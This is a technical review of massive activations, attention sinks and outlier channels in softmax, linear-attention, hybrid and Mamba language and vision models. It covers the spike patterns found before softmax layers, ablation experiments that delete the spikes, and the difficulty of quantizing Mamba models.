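Qiu and colleagues compared pure softmax and pure linear models at only one size, 2 billion weights. Training settings alone can greatly change the peak of a softmax model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay, amount of text and optimizer settings in 7-billion-weight experiments and got peaks from 1,447 to 12,275. Raising one of AdamW's averaging constants from 0.95 to 0.999 lowered the peak from 3,818 to 1,855. The highest peak was 8.5 times the lowest, a larger difference than the 5.5-fold gap between the gated softmax model and the linear one. Training every model with the same settings removes much of this problem, but a learning rate that suits one architecture may suit another less well.

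The linear model's advantage in loss may also depend on size. *Mixture of Layers with Hybrid Attention* (2026) compares Gated DeltaNet with softmax in small models of increasing width. Gated DeltaNet's perplexity was 2.79 points lower at a width of 128 channels and 1.12 lower at 512, but softmax's was 0.10 lower at 1,024. The Qwen models are wider, at 2,048 channels, and the linear one still had the lower loss. The two sets of experiments differ in too many ways to say at what size the advantage would end, and neither shows that a much larger linear model would match softmax.

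A peak is also a single value measured at one point in training. The softmax baseline's peak rose above 40,000 before falling to 6,000 by the end of training. The paper doesn't show how the linear model's peak changed during training, so the ratio between the two could have been quite different halfway through.

### Kurtosis and replications

In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, mean kurtosis was two to three times lower in linear attention models than in softmax models. This agrees with the smaller peaks, though the models differ in size and training. Softmax models also differ among themselves. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) measured an excess kurtosis of 24 in Llama-3.2-3B and 140 in Qwen3-1.7B at the inputs to the query, key and value matrices. The two papers' figures come from different measurements, so the comparison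 is rough, but these two softmax models differ by a larger factor than softmax and linear models do on average.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics* also tracked kurtosis throughout training for a gated linear attention model with 1.3 billion weights and a softmax model, Qwen3, with 1.7 billion. The linear model's weights had clearly lighter tails than the softmax model's, but its activations did not. Their kurtosis was about as volatile as in the softmax model, with fewer but sharper bursts. When the activations were divided into 16-by-16 blocks, as some 4-bit number formats require, every architecture had blocks with extreme values.

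Linear attention can also move large values to places where peak activation isn't measured. In the gated linear attention model, the projection that sets the decay gates produced values of up to about 350. These values never enter the residual stream, but they are still a problem for low-precision arithmetic.

The same team also found that as its softmax model trained, attention became more concentrated and the largest attention score rose from 4 to 10. This fits the do-nothing account, though the researchers say their conclusions rest largely on correlations.

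In the feed-forward layers, the matching rows of SwiGLU's two input matrices became more closely aligned in the softmax model than in the linear one. These rows produce spikes when they are nearly parallel, so this would be expected if the need for an attention sink pushes feed-forward layers to become amplifiers during training. However, the two models also differ in size, which could explain the difference.

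Su and colleagues provide the closest replication of the Qwen comparison. They analysed models that another group had trained with a common recipe at each size. The models cover five linear attention designs at 340 million and 1.3 billion weights, and use softmax in anywhere from none to all 24 of their attention layers. Su and colleagues measured the largest value at the sink token instead of the peak over all tokens, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with 510 or 6,000. The trend is the same, though, with large values at the sink token persisting through more of the network when more layers use softmax.

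## Where the spikes appear when softmax and linear layers alternate

In a hybrid model, softmax and linear layers share one residual stream, which allows a sharper test than comparing whole models. If the softmax heads create the need for spikes, the spikes should appear next to the softmax layers and fade between them. Su and colleagues looked for this pattern in 52 models released by another group, then trained small hybrids to test what determines where the spikes form.

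### Models and measurements

The released models cover five linear attention designs at 340 million and 1.3 billion weights: RetNet, gated linear attention, DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and HGRN, a recurrent design whose state is a vector instead of a matrix. Every model has 24 layers, each with a token-mixing step and a feed-forward step. Softmax is used in 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the mixing steps, and one additional model of each size uses it in all 24. The smaller models were trained on 20 billion tokens and the larger ones on 100 billion.

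In the paper's notation, "12:1" means that one layer in 12 uses softmax, so its "3:1" models have eight softmax layers out of 24. The Qwen hybrids have a smaller share, one layer in four.

In hybrid models, the token with the largest activation often changes from one layer to the next, so tracking the peak over all tokens would combine values from different tokens. Su and colleagues instead pick the token that receives the most attention on average across all heads of the softmax layers, which is the first token in most texts, and record its largest absolute activation after each layer. In the test text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", large values appeared mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop, the same positions as in LLaMA2-7B. This method tracks massive activations at sink tokens, so it provides no evidence about outlier channels.

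The method can't choose a sink token in models without softmax layers, so the researchers plot the first token for those models. They also plot it for the softmax-only models, where its large value stays roughly constant through most of the middle layers, as in ordinary Transformers. They give no peak values for either kind of model, so their study can't confirm the size of the gap between 6,000 and 510 in the Qwen experiment.

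The reported figures closest to a purely linear model's come from hybrids with two softmax layers. In the ten linear layers between the two spikes, the sink token's largest value averaged between 15 and 42 in the 1.3-billion-parameter models and between 8 and 36 in the smaller ones. These layers sit between softmax layers, so they only roughly approximate a purely linear model.

### Spikes just before the softmax layers

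In the hybrids with two softmax layers, each softmax layer follows a block of 11 linear layers. Su and colleagues counted how often the sink token's largest value in a block occurred in the block's last layer, directly before the softmax layer. Over 500 texts, from encyclopedia articles to Python code, this happened in 99.4% to 100% of cases for each of the ten combinations of design and size.

Chance alone would give 9.1%, or one in 11, but that is too low a baseline because values in the residual stream tend to grow as layers add to it, so the last layer of a block often holds the largest value for any token. The results for ordinary tokens, which exclude the three strongest sinks in each text, show this effect. The table covers the larger models, and its last two columns compare the value just before the softmax layer with the largest value earlier in the block.

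| Linear design | Sink token: largest value in last layer | Ordinary tokens: largest value in last layer | Sink token: size relative to earlier layers | Ordinary tokens: size relative to earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 99.9% | 57.1% | 6.5 times | 1.0 times |
| HGRN | 100% | 93.3% | 20 times | 1.4 times |
| Gated linear attention | 100% | 75.9% | 13 times | 1.2 times |
| DeltaNet | 100% | 57.6% | 7.3 times | 1.0 times |
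| Gated DeltaNet | 100% | 81.2% | 8.2 times | 1.2 times |

The jump in size is better evidence than the position. Ordinary tokens barely change before a softmax layer, while the sink token's largest value grows by a factor of 6 to 20. The exception was the small DeltaNet model, where the value slightly less than doubled.

### What happens between softmax layers

After a softmax layer, the spike can either disappear or persist until the next one. To measure this, let $m_\ell$ be the sink token's largest absolute value after layer $\ell$, and let $p$ and $p'$ be the layers just before two successive softmax layers. The retention score averages

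$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{m_\ell}{\min(m_p,\, m_{p'})}\right)$$

over the linear layers between the two spikes. If the spikes are 200 and 300 and a layer between them holds 50, that layer scores 25%.

The table gives the retention score for the 1.3-billion-weight models, followed by the average size of the value between spikes.

| Linear design | 2 softmax layers | 4 softmax layers | 8 softmax layers |
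|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 18.8%; 25 | 60.0%; 103 | 85.4%; 237 |
| HGRN | 7.2%; 15 | 40.2%; 133 | 92.5%; 369 |
| Gated linear attention | 27.3%; 38 | 51.7%; 71 | 88.0%; 361 |
| DeltaNet | 23.1%; 42 | 44.6%; 85 | 84.4%; 406 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18.4%; 33 | 26.6%; 34 | 77.8%; 304 |

The spikes are isolated when there are few softmax layers, but with eight they merge into a plateau that resembles the constant large values of an ordinary Transformer. Retention rose with each increase in the number of softmax layers in both model sizes, and the absolute values rose in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was the small Gated DeltaNet model, where the value between spikes fell from 20 to 16 as the number of softmax layers went from two to four.

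Retention rises partly because the spikes are closer together. The score averages over ten linear layers in a model with two softmax layers, four in a model with four, and one in a model with eight. A single layer close to both spikes is more likely to hold a large value than a layer five steps away from either. The model with eight could still have removed the spike after each softmax layer, leaving a small value in the one linear layer, but it did not.

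Dividing the average value between spikes by the retention score roughly estimates the spikes' height. In the larger Gated DeltaNet models, this is about 180 with two softmax layers and 390 with eight. Both estimates exceed 100, the cutoff in the usual definition of a massive activation. The definition also requires a value 1,000 times the median, which these estimates would meet only if the median were below about 0.2 and 0.4, respectively.

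### Moving the softmax layer

The results so far are correlations in released models. The strongest causal evidence comes from three Gated DeltaNet models that Su and colleagues trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens each. The models have 340 million weights each and differ only in whether their single softmax layer is at layer 4, 12 or 20.

| Position of the softmax layer | Spike just before it | Largest value in the last layer before softmax | Perplexity | Accuracy at extracting fields from documents |
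|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | Weak | 99.5% | 14.00 | 8.0% |
| Layer 12 | Pronounced | 100% | 13.78 | 60.4% |
| Layer 20 | Largest | 100% | 13.84 | 53.7% |

In each model, the spike formed directly before the softmax layer. With softmax at layer 12, it was visible after 1 billion training tokens and then became sharper. A 1.3-billion-weight model with softmax at the same layer had a weak spike after 5 billion tokens and a pronounced one after 10 billion.

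A softmax layer that comes after layer 11 can't affect layer 11's output during a forward pass, so the link between them must form during training. This is direct evidence against the proposal in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* that early layers produce spikes independently of sinks and that the spikes then cause the sinks.

The spike grew with the depth of the softmax layer, though the layer's position doesn't fully determine the spike's size. The study doesn't isolate the reason. Three layers may be too few for a model with softmax at layer 4 to steer the first token towards the trigger direction of a feed-forward layer. But in LLaMA2-7B the spikes appear in the second of 32 blocks, so a few layers can be enough, at least in a larger model. The model with the weakest spike was also far worse at extracting fields, though the weak spike may not be the cause, because a softmax layer that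 early has less processed information to retrieve.

These experiments cover one linear design, and the researchers trained the other two positions only at 340 million weights. They trained each configuration once. The paper's confidence intervals come from resampling the test texts, so they don't show how much the results would vary with the random seed.

### One spike from start to finish

Su and colleagues traced one spike through a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model with two softmax layers. They found the channel where the sink token had its largest value after layer 11, and tracked the token's value in that channel across layers. Plotting the largest value at each layer instead could have joined unrelated values from different channels into one curve.

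Layer 11, which uses linear attention, added an extreme value to the channel. In layer 12, which uses softmax attention, later tokens then gave the sink token a disproportionate share of their attention. Layer 12 also added a large value of the opposite sign, which removed most of the spike. The same cycle occurs in LLaMA2-7B, but its spikes last through nearly the whole network before being cancelled, compared with about one layer in the hybrid.

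The researchers suggest that plateaus come from the same cycle as single spikes, but with a later cancellation. In models with eight softmax layers, a large value would appear before a softmax layer and persist through the linear layers until an update of the opposite sign cancels it. This is plausible, but less well established than the explanation for single spikes. The plateau plots show the largest channel at each layer, which may not be the same channel throughout, so they can't show that one value persists.

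The study does not establish what determines when a model cancels a spike. An experiment on six trained Gated DeltaNet hybrids suggests that linear layers do not work better without the spike, even though RMSNorm shrinks the rest of the sink token's vector whenever a spike is present. The researchers ran each text normally and recorded the four largest values of the first token at every softmax layer's input. In a second run, they kept the same channels large in the linear layers between the spikes.

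Average accuracy on four retrieval tasks rose in all six models. The smallest gain was from 42.8% to 43.3%, in the larger model with two softmax layers, and the largest was from 31.0% to 34.9%, in the smaller model with eight. In a separate test on the two models with eight softmax layers, applying the same rule to random channels or to an ordinary token gave almost no gain. Perplexity and scores on commonsense questions also hardly changed. The spike evidently does little harm to the linear layers and may even be of some use to them, so harm is unlikely to explain why hybrids cancel it.

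The method also needs two passes over each text, and its benefit in a large model is unclear. In Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy on 198 difficult science questions rose from 77.8% to 78.8%, a difference of two questions.

### Gates on the softmax layers and gates on the linear layers

If spikes exist because softmax heads can't easily output zero, gates on the softmax layers should shrink the spikes, and gates elsewhere should matter less. Su and colleagues tested both predictions with Gated DeltaNet models of 340 million weights, which already have output gates on their linear layers. One version added output gates to the softmax layers, with one gate value per channel, following Qiu and colleagues' design. The other version only removed the output gates from all the linear layers.

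In the model with one softmax layer, adding a gate to that layer greatly reduced the spike, leaving a small peak that lasted throughout training. Removing the gates from the other 23 layers raised the spike only moderately. The model with eight softmax layers behaved the same way, and its plateau shrank markedly once the softmax layers had gates. The position of the gates therefore matters more than their number, as the do-nothing account predicts. The paper shows these changes only as curves, so they can't be compared exactly with the earlier gating experiments.

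The retention score is misleading here because it compares the plateau with the neighbouring spikes, and both shrank with gates on the softmax layers. The score rose from 90.6% to 99.5% even though the plateau was much lower.

Gating also had a smaller effect in the Qwen experiment, lowering the hybrid's peak only from 1,800 to 1,100. This may be because the Qwen figure is a maximum over all tokens, so outlier channels can keep it high, while the curves here follow only the first token.

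Gates changed perplexity very little, from 13.78 to 13.80 with one softmax layer and from 13.74 to 13.68 with eight. Their effect on retrieval was large but inconsistent. When the model had to find a number hidden in an essay, gates cut accuracy from 97% to 17% with one softmax layer, but only from 99% to 98% with eight. In a harder version, where the hidden item was a long random identifier, gates cut accuracy from 64% to 5% with eight softmax layers and raised it from 26% to 31% with one.

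These swings may be mostly noise. The 1.3-billion-weight model with one softmax layer scored 2.6% on the harder test, despite training on five times as much text as its smaller counterpart, which scored 25.8%. With one run per configuration, the retrieval scores can't show whether smaller spikes hurt a model's performance.

### Twelve public hybrids

The causal tests involve models far smaller than those people use in practice. To see whether the pattern holds at scale, Su and colleagues traced the first token in 12 public models from four families. Two families mix softmax attention with linear attention, and two mix it with Mamba-2.

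| Family | Linear-time layers | Softmax layers | Total weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear (Moonshot) | Kimi Delta Attention, a gated delta rule | 7 of 27 | 48 billion, base and instruction-tuned |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | Gated DeltaNet | 1 in 4, with output gates | 35 billion (base and instruction-tuned), 122 billion, 397 billion |
| Nemotron-H (Nvidia) | Mamba-2 | 4 of 28, 5 of 50 and 10 of 64 | 8, 47 and 56 billion |
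| Zamba2 (Zyphra) | Mamba-2 | 6 of 38, 9 of 54 and 13 of 81 | 1.2, 2.7 and 7 billion |

Spikes just before softmax layers appeared in all four families, and large values often persisted through part of the linear or Mamba layers in between. For each model, the researchers plotted the test sentence and one text from each of five domains. The positions of the spikes hardly changed from text to text or with instruction tuning, but their sizes did. Spike size didn't rise consistently with the number of weights.

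The softmax layers in the 47-billion-weight Nemotron-H model are unevenly spaced, and its spikes still follow them. The uneven spacing is useful because regular spikes in a model with softmax at every fourth layer could come from some other feature that repeats every four layers. The 1.2-billion-weight version of Zamba2 uses the same Transformer block, with small adjustments, at six different depths, and its spikes still recur near those positions.

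Qwen3.5 uses linear attention in three quarters of its layers and gated softmax attention in the rest, both of which should shrink spikes. Spikes and plateaus remain visible in its activation curves, but they are small. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, the activations of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B fell well short of the usual definition of a massive activation. The location of the spikes therefore varies less across models than their size, and a model can show the pattern without having massive activations in the strict sense.

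These traces come from finished models that differ in many ways, so they can't show what causes the spikes. They do make it less likely that the results of the moved-layer experiment hold only for small models.

### Deleting four values

Su and colleagues also tested whether trained hybrids depend on the spikes. They set the first token's largest values to zero at the input of every softmax layer and measured average accuracy on ten tasks: three commonsense tests, four retrieval tasks with real documents or questions, and three synthetic retrieval tasks. All six models use Gated DeltaNet.

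| Model | Normal | Largest value deleted | Four largest deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million, 2 softmax layers | 36.0% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| 340 million, 4 softmax layers | 35.7% | 25.7% | 23.1% |
| 340 million, 8 softmax layers | 46.6% | 25.2% | 17.0% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 softmax layers | 62.5% | 62.6% | 25.9% |
| 1.3 billion, 4 softmax layers | 63.6% | 60.6% | 49.6% |
| 1.3 billion, 8 softmax layers | 65.4% | 60.8% | 34.8% |
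| Average | 51.6% | 43.2% | 29.4% |

Deleting four values per softmax layer cut average accuracy from 51.6% to 29.4%. In the smaller models, deleting one value caused much of the drop. Deleting one value barely affected the larger models, presumably because other channels also marked the sink, as in Pythia, where removing any one of three spike channels had little effect. Deleting more values didn't always lower accuracy further. In the 1.3-billion-weight model with four softmax layers, accuracy was 44.7% with two values deleted and 49.6% with four deleted.

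In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with two softmax layers, deleting four values hurt retrieval far more than commonsense reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100% to zero on the test of finding a number hidden in essays, but only from 73.3% to 70.6% on a test of physical common sense. These models include softmax layers largely for precise recall, so damage to those layers should affect recall first.

For the two models with eight softmax layers, the researchers added controls on the four retrieval tasks with real documents or questions:

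| Change at each softmax input | 340 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 47.1% |
| Four largest values set to zero | 4.5% | 28.9% |
| Four random values set to zero | 29.3% | 47.1% |
| Four largest values set to the channel's average over the text | 21.9% | 21.9% |
| Four largest values set to zero, RMSNorm's divisor unchanged | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The fourth row does not contradict the earlier finding that LLaMA2-7B works almost normally when its massive activations are set to their average values, because the two experiments use different averages. The LLaMA2-7B experiment used the average of the spike itself over many texts, which is still huge. Here, the average is over all the tokens in one text, most of which have no spike, so the replacement is much smaller than the original.

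Deleting random values is a weak control because ordinary values are tiny next to a spike. Su and colleagues searched for four other values at the same token whose deletion would remove as much from the vector, to within 5%, and found none in either model. The largest alternatives typically had only 7% of the spikes' combined length in one model and 17% in the other. The experiment shows that these hybrids need a few very large values at the sink token, but it can't separate the importance of those particular channels from the effect of removing most of the token's vector.

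## Outliers measured inside Mamba models

Models built only from Mamba layers contain no softmax attention, so under the do-nothing account they should have few massive activations but still have outlier channels. The main evidence that Mamba's activations are smooth is their low per-channel kurtosis, but this measure can miss outlier channels. Researchers trying to quantize Mamba have measured its activations more directly.

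In the original Mamba block, an input projection feeds two branches. In the first, a short convolution and SiLU produce the scan input $x$. The block computes the step size $\Delta$, the key and the query from $x$. The scan, the recurrence that updates the state, then produces the scan output $y$. The block multiplies $y$ by the gate from the second branch and passes the result to the output projection. Most of the measurements come from inside this block, so they aren't directly comparable with the residual-stream peaks of other models.

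"Smooth" also has a second meaning in this literature. Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, use it for how gradually a token's vector changes from layer to layer. Their score is the average size of

$$h^{(l+1)} - \tfrac12\big(h^{(l)} + h^{(l+2)}\big),$$

the gap between one layer's vector and the midpoint of its neighbours. On inputs of 2,000 tokens, Mamba-2.8B was the smoothest model, at 0.19, but Mamba2-2.7B scored 1.93, rougher than the Transformers Pythia-2.8B (0.28) and GPT-Neo-2.7B (0.98). The score rises with the overall scale of the activations. By cosine similarity, which ignores scale, Mamba-2.8B's token vectors changed direction between layers far more than Pythia's did. Neither measure detects outliers.

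### Outlier channels at the linear layers

*Mamba-PTQ* (Intel Labs, 2024), an early study of outliers in Mamba language models, recorded each channel's largest absolute value at the inputs of four linear layers: the input projection; the layer that computes the step size, key and query; the layer that expands the step size; and the output projection. The layer that expands the step size had almost no outliers. At the other three, less than 1% of channels lay more than six standard deviations from the mean. In the 130-million-weight model, whose scan has 1,536 channels, that is at most 15 channels.

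The outlier channels at the input projection were mostly the same from block to block, while those at the other two layers had no regular pattern. The input projection reads the residual stream, whose channels all blocks share, but the inner channels of one block have no fixed connection to those of the next. The consistent channels are therefore probably outlier channels of the residual stream itself, even though Mamba has no softmax attention. This fits the proposal by Qiu and colleagues that such channels exist to rescale the vector inside RMSNorm.

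When the researchers set the outlier channels to zero, average accuracy dropped by 12.61% in the 130-million-weight model and by 17.49% in the 2.8-billion-weight model. The main text doesn't describe a matching test on random channels, or a test that sets the outlier channels to their average values. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting massive activations to their average values hardly hurt LLaMA2-7B. The drop in accuracy shows that the Mamba models use these channels, but it doesn't show whether the channels carry information about the text.

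*Mamba-PTQ* attributes the difficulty of quantizing Mamba to activation outliers. Its results for the 1.4-billion-weight model support this on one test but not on another:

| Precision | LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 64.95% | 59.11% |
| 8-bit weights | 63.01% | 44.71% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 55.35% | 43.84% |

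On LAMBADA, most of the loss came from quantizing the activations. On HellaSwag, quantizing the weights lowered the score by 14 points, and quantizing the activations as well lowered it by less than one more point, so activation outliers can't be the main cause of the loss there.

### Large values in the scan output

The *Mamba-PTQ* experiments left the scan output $y$ at full precision. In *Quamba*, Chiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that $y$ had the largest outliers of the tensors they examined around the scan. In Mamba models with 130 million to 2.8 billion weights, some scan outputs reached 100 or more, and the outliers were larger in later layers. The scan input $x$ typically stayed below 10.

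They also compared the last layers of Mamba-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B on the same text. The outputs of Llama's softmax attention were smooth, and its outliers appeared inside the feed-forward layer. If softmax magnified extreme scores into extreme outputs, the outliers should have appeared in the attention outputs. Averaging limits what a softmax head can output, while Mamba's scan has no such limit. However, attention outputs aren't always smooth, since Bondarenko and colleagues measured values as high as 735 in BERT's attention outputs.

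The scan input causes trouble despite its small values. Chiang and colleagues quantized it in several ways, with the rest of the model already in 8 bits, and measured accuracy on LAMBADA:

| Treatment of the scan input | Mamba-1.4B | Mamba-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model at full precision | 63.82% | 67.51% |
| 8 bits, largest value sets the scale | 44.89% | 55.71% |
| 8 bits, top 0.001% of values clipped | 60.43% | 65.67% |
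| 8 bits, logarithmic scale | 63.57% | 67.51% |

At most 0.1% of the values in $x$ are outliers, yet they lower the larger model's accuracy by 12 points. Peak size seems to be a poor guide to how much damage an outlier does. Rounding errors in $x$ enter the state and stay there for many tokens. If each error in $x$ has size at most $\epsilon$, the key matrix multiplies its size by at most $b$, and the state keeps at most a fraction $a$ of itself at each step, then the total error is at most $\epsilon b/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.99$, the total can reach 100 times the largest error added in one step, and the state's own entries can build up in the same way. This bound treats the key, query and step size as fixed, but Mamba computes all three from $x$, so errors in $x$ affect them too.

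Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *MambaQuant* that the scan itself produces the large values in its output by amplifying channels that already have high values. The scan's decay factors lie between 0 and 1, so repeated multiplication by them can only shrink old entries, but channels can still end up at very different sizes if their entries decay at different rates. With a constant input of 1 and a small step size, a Mamba state settles near $1/a$, where $a$ is here the channel's learned decay rate, so a channel with $a = 0.1$ reaches about 10 and one with $a = 1$ reaches about 1. Such differences would produce outlier channels without softmax.

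A standard remedy, the Hadamard rotation, mixes all channels with weights of equal size and varying sign. It works well on an isolated outlier but less well on correlated channels. If two channels both hold 1, the rotation gives

$$\frac{1+1}{\sqrt2} \approx 1.41 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-1}{\sqrt2} = 0,$$

which is less even than before. Xu and colleagues first rotate the data into uncorrelated directions and then apply the Hadamard rotation. If direction $j$ has variance $\lambda_j$, every one of the $m$ resulting channels has the same variance, $\frac1m\sum_j \lambda_j$. An existing rotation method designed for Transformers cost a small image model 21% accuracy at 8 bits, while their method lost less than 1% on image and language models. This suggests that Mamba's large values often occur in groups of related channels, unlike the few isolated values of a massive activation. But Chiang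 and colleagues needed only the plain rotation for the scan output, together with clipping of the scan input, to bring Mamba-2.8B within 0.9 points of full accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also found outliers in the weights of the gate projection. These may help explain why quantizing only the weights to 8 bits lowered Mamba's HellaSwag accuracy so much.

The recurrent state also has outliers. *Q-Mamba* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) found them along both of the state's dimensions and gave each dimension its own quantization scales. Quantization errors in the state can do far more damage than errors elsewhere. When *PTQ4VM* (Cho, Lee et al., 2024) quantized only the state of a small vision Mamba to 8 bits, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 6.8%. Quantizing only the linear layers lowered it to 57.8%.

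Later methods have made 8-bit Mamba practical without removing the outliers. *Quamba2* (2025), the successor to *Quamba*, groups similar channels of the scan input and gives parts of the key and query separate scales. Its 8-billion-weight model loses 1.6% accuracy on average. According to *Late Breaking Results* (2026), these group-wise scales help Mamba-2 models but improve the original Mamba only slightly. A 2026 review, *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, still recommends rotating the scan output and clipping the scan input.

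Mamba is still hard to quantize at 4 bits. When Chiang and colleagues adapted a Transformer method to Mamba-2.8B, average accuracy on six tasks fell from 63.1% to 30.2%. The same kind of method raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B only from 5.47 to 6.10. The models differ in size, and the method suits Transformers better, so the comparison doesn't show that Mamba has worse outliers. But it is evidence that removing softmax doesn't make a model's activations easy to compress.

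### Near-zero values in Nemotron 3.5

Nvidia's report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes hybrids of Mamba-2 and softmax attention. The larger model has 120 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for each token. The report describes a different problem, a large number of values at the input to the Mamba output projection that were close to zero but not exactly zero.

The 4-bit format NVFP4 stores numbers in blocks of 16 with a shared scale. The available magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 times that scale. Magnitudes below 0.25 times the scale, or 1/24 of the block's largest value, round to zero. At the Mamba output projection, 27.6% of the values fell below this limit. In the expert feed-forward layers, 90–99% of the corresponding inputs are already exactly zero, so rounding can zero out far fewer values. The report attributes the difference to the gate's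 SiLU function, which turns negative inputs into small numbers rather than exact zeros.

The rounding limit depends on the largest value in each block, so the 27.6% also reflects how uneven the values within each block are. If the values followed a normal distribution, only about 7% would fall below the limit. The activations are therefore unevenly distributed, but without the spikes commonly reported in Transformers. The lack of spikes may be partly because Mamba-2 applies an RMSNorm after the gate and before the output projection. The scan outputs above 100 in the original Mamba occur before the gate.

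The engineers suggest a rotation or higher activation precision to keep the small values. In a separate test of the projection's weights, going from 8 to 4 bits left accuracy unchanged but made answers longer on all six benchmarks, by 27% on a test of computer use. The released 4-bit model therefore keeps Mamba's linear layers in 8 bits.

These results cover one point in the block, so they don't rule out spikes in the residual stream. Su and colleagues found such spikes just before the softmax layers of the older Nemotron-H models.

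### Large values at particular tokens

The largest activations in any Mamba-based model described here come from a hybrid of Mamba and softmax attention. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) describes two models from AI21 Labs. The larger has 398 billion weights, one softmax attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and mixture-of-experts layers in place of every second feed-forward layer. During pretraining, the outputs of the last Mamba layers and of some experts gradually grew to 4 million for certain tokens.

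Training was unaffected because it used a 16-bit format with a very wide range. Some software for running quantized models supports only another 16-bit format, which can't represent activations above about 65,000. The team therefore added to the training loss a penalty proportional to the average squared activation. Squaring makes the outliers account for nearly all of the penalty. In a vector of 8,192 channels where one value is 4 million and the rest are 1, the outlier contributes about two billion times as much as all the others combined.

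With a penalty coefficient of $10^{-5}$, the largest values fell to between 2,000 and 3,000 almost immediately. Coefficients up to at least $10^{-3}$ had no effect on training, and the model scored the same on the full set of evaluations in the narrower format. The values therefore don't need to be so extreme, as expected, since RMSNorm rescales them before later layers use them. But the remaining values are about as large as the biggest spike in LLaMA2-7B, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could work without spikes.

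These are token-specific spikes, but the model contains both Mamba and softmax attention, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Some experts may add the spikes and the last Mamba layers may cancel them, while feed-forward layers do both in ordinary Transformers. The report doesn't give the signs of the values or the depth of the experts, so this is only a possibility.

Vision Mamba gives a cleaner test, because its backbone has no softmax attention. Cho and colleagues studied four families of these image models and found three separate problems at the inputs of the linear layers:

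- A few channels had outliers whatever the image.
- Token positions differed from each other in consistent ways, and the differences grew in later blocks.
- About 98% of the values lay in a very narrow range, but in the Vision Mamba (Vim) family the tails extended beyond 10,000.

With a single 8-bit scale and a maximum of 10,000, every value below about 39 rounds to zero. The class token, which some of these models use for their final prediction, has much smaller values than the image tokens, so this rounding affects it most. Quantizing the linear layers of the smallest Vim model lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 57.8%. Keeping only the class token at 16 bits raised accuracy to 73.6%.

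*Mamba-R* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that the tokens with the longest vectors in Vim mostly represent background areas of the image. Token vectors were shorter than 100 in early layers, but those of the outlier tokens averaged more than 4,000 by layer 23. Such tokens also occur in vision Transformers, mainly in larger models, but Vim's had longer vectors, were more common, and appeared even in its smallest version.

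A large norm alone doesn't identify a massive activation. A vector with a norm of 4,000 spread evenly over 768 channels would have a magnitude of only about 144 in each. The high-norm tokens also don't behave like do-nothing sinks, because they carry information about the whole image. Classifying images from only the 5% of tokens with the largest norms gave 81.0% accuracy, compared with 81.1% from all tokens and 79.3% from the 80% with the smallest norms.

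*Mamba-R* adds register tokens, extra learned tokens that don't depend on the image, to give the model somewhere else to store global information. Vision Transformers usually place registers at one end of the sequence, but *Mamba-R* spreads 12 of them evenly through it because Mamba reads tokens in order. With registers, fewer tokens had very large norms, and the base model's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.9%. *Mamba-R* also uses the registers for its final prediction and has a different training schedule, so the gain may not come only from removing outliers.

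High-norm background tokens in Vim show that token-specific outliers can form without softmax, at least in image models. The studies of pure Mamba language models measured activations mainly inside the block, so they don't establish how large the first token's spikes are in the residual stream.

### The state sink

Mamba language models also process the first token differently. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found that the step size $\Delta$ is disproportionately large at the marker that opens a text and at newlines, which they call the state sink. Unlike softmax weights, step sizes don't have to sum to 1.

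The block computes the step size as $\Delta = \ln(1+e^z)$ from a learned function $z$ of the token. At $z = -5$, $\Delta$ is about 0.007, and a channel with a decay rate of 1 keeps 99% of its old state. At $z = 0.5$, $\Delta$ is about 0.97, and the same channel keeps only 38% and writes the new token strongly. For each of four types of token, Jiang and Zhang classified a channel or head as responding to that type if its average $z$ was at least 0.5 higher on those tokens than on others. In the 2.8-billion-weight Mamba, 29.4% of channels responded only to the opening marker. In the 2.7-billion-weight Mamba-2, where all the channels of a head share one step size, 5.0% of heads responded only to the opening marker, and another 35.4% responded to exactly two types of token.

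They then silenced the units that responded only to the opening marker and measured the loss on the first eight tokens after it. In Mamba-2.8B, the loss rose by 2.13 nats more than when they silenced a random set of the same size, or about eight times the perplexity. In the 2.7-billion-weight Mamba-2, the difference was 1.84 nats. Both models had found a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text in all 30 trials, but failed every time with these units silenced.

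A stricter control silenced the other units with the largest average magnitude of $z$ across all tokens. This left retrieval intact in Mamba-2 but destroyed it in the original Mamba, so in the original model the failure isn't specific to units that respond to the opening marker.

Changing the step size directly gave a different picture from silencing the units. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, on the same eight tokens:

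| Model | Units changed | Step size altered | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130 million weights | Channels | 3.02 | 3.97 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | Channels | 1.71 | 1.87 |
| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | Heads | 0.10 | 1.49 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7 billion | Heads | 0.03 | 1.73 |

In the original Mamba, the researchers set the step size to zero, which stops the token from writing to the state at all. In Mamba-2, they removed only the part of the step size that depends on the token and kept the learned default. The Mamba-2 intervention isolates the state sink more precisely, and removing the sink hardly affected the loss. The heads matter, but apparently not because they respond strongly to the opening marker.

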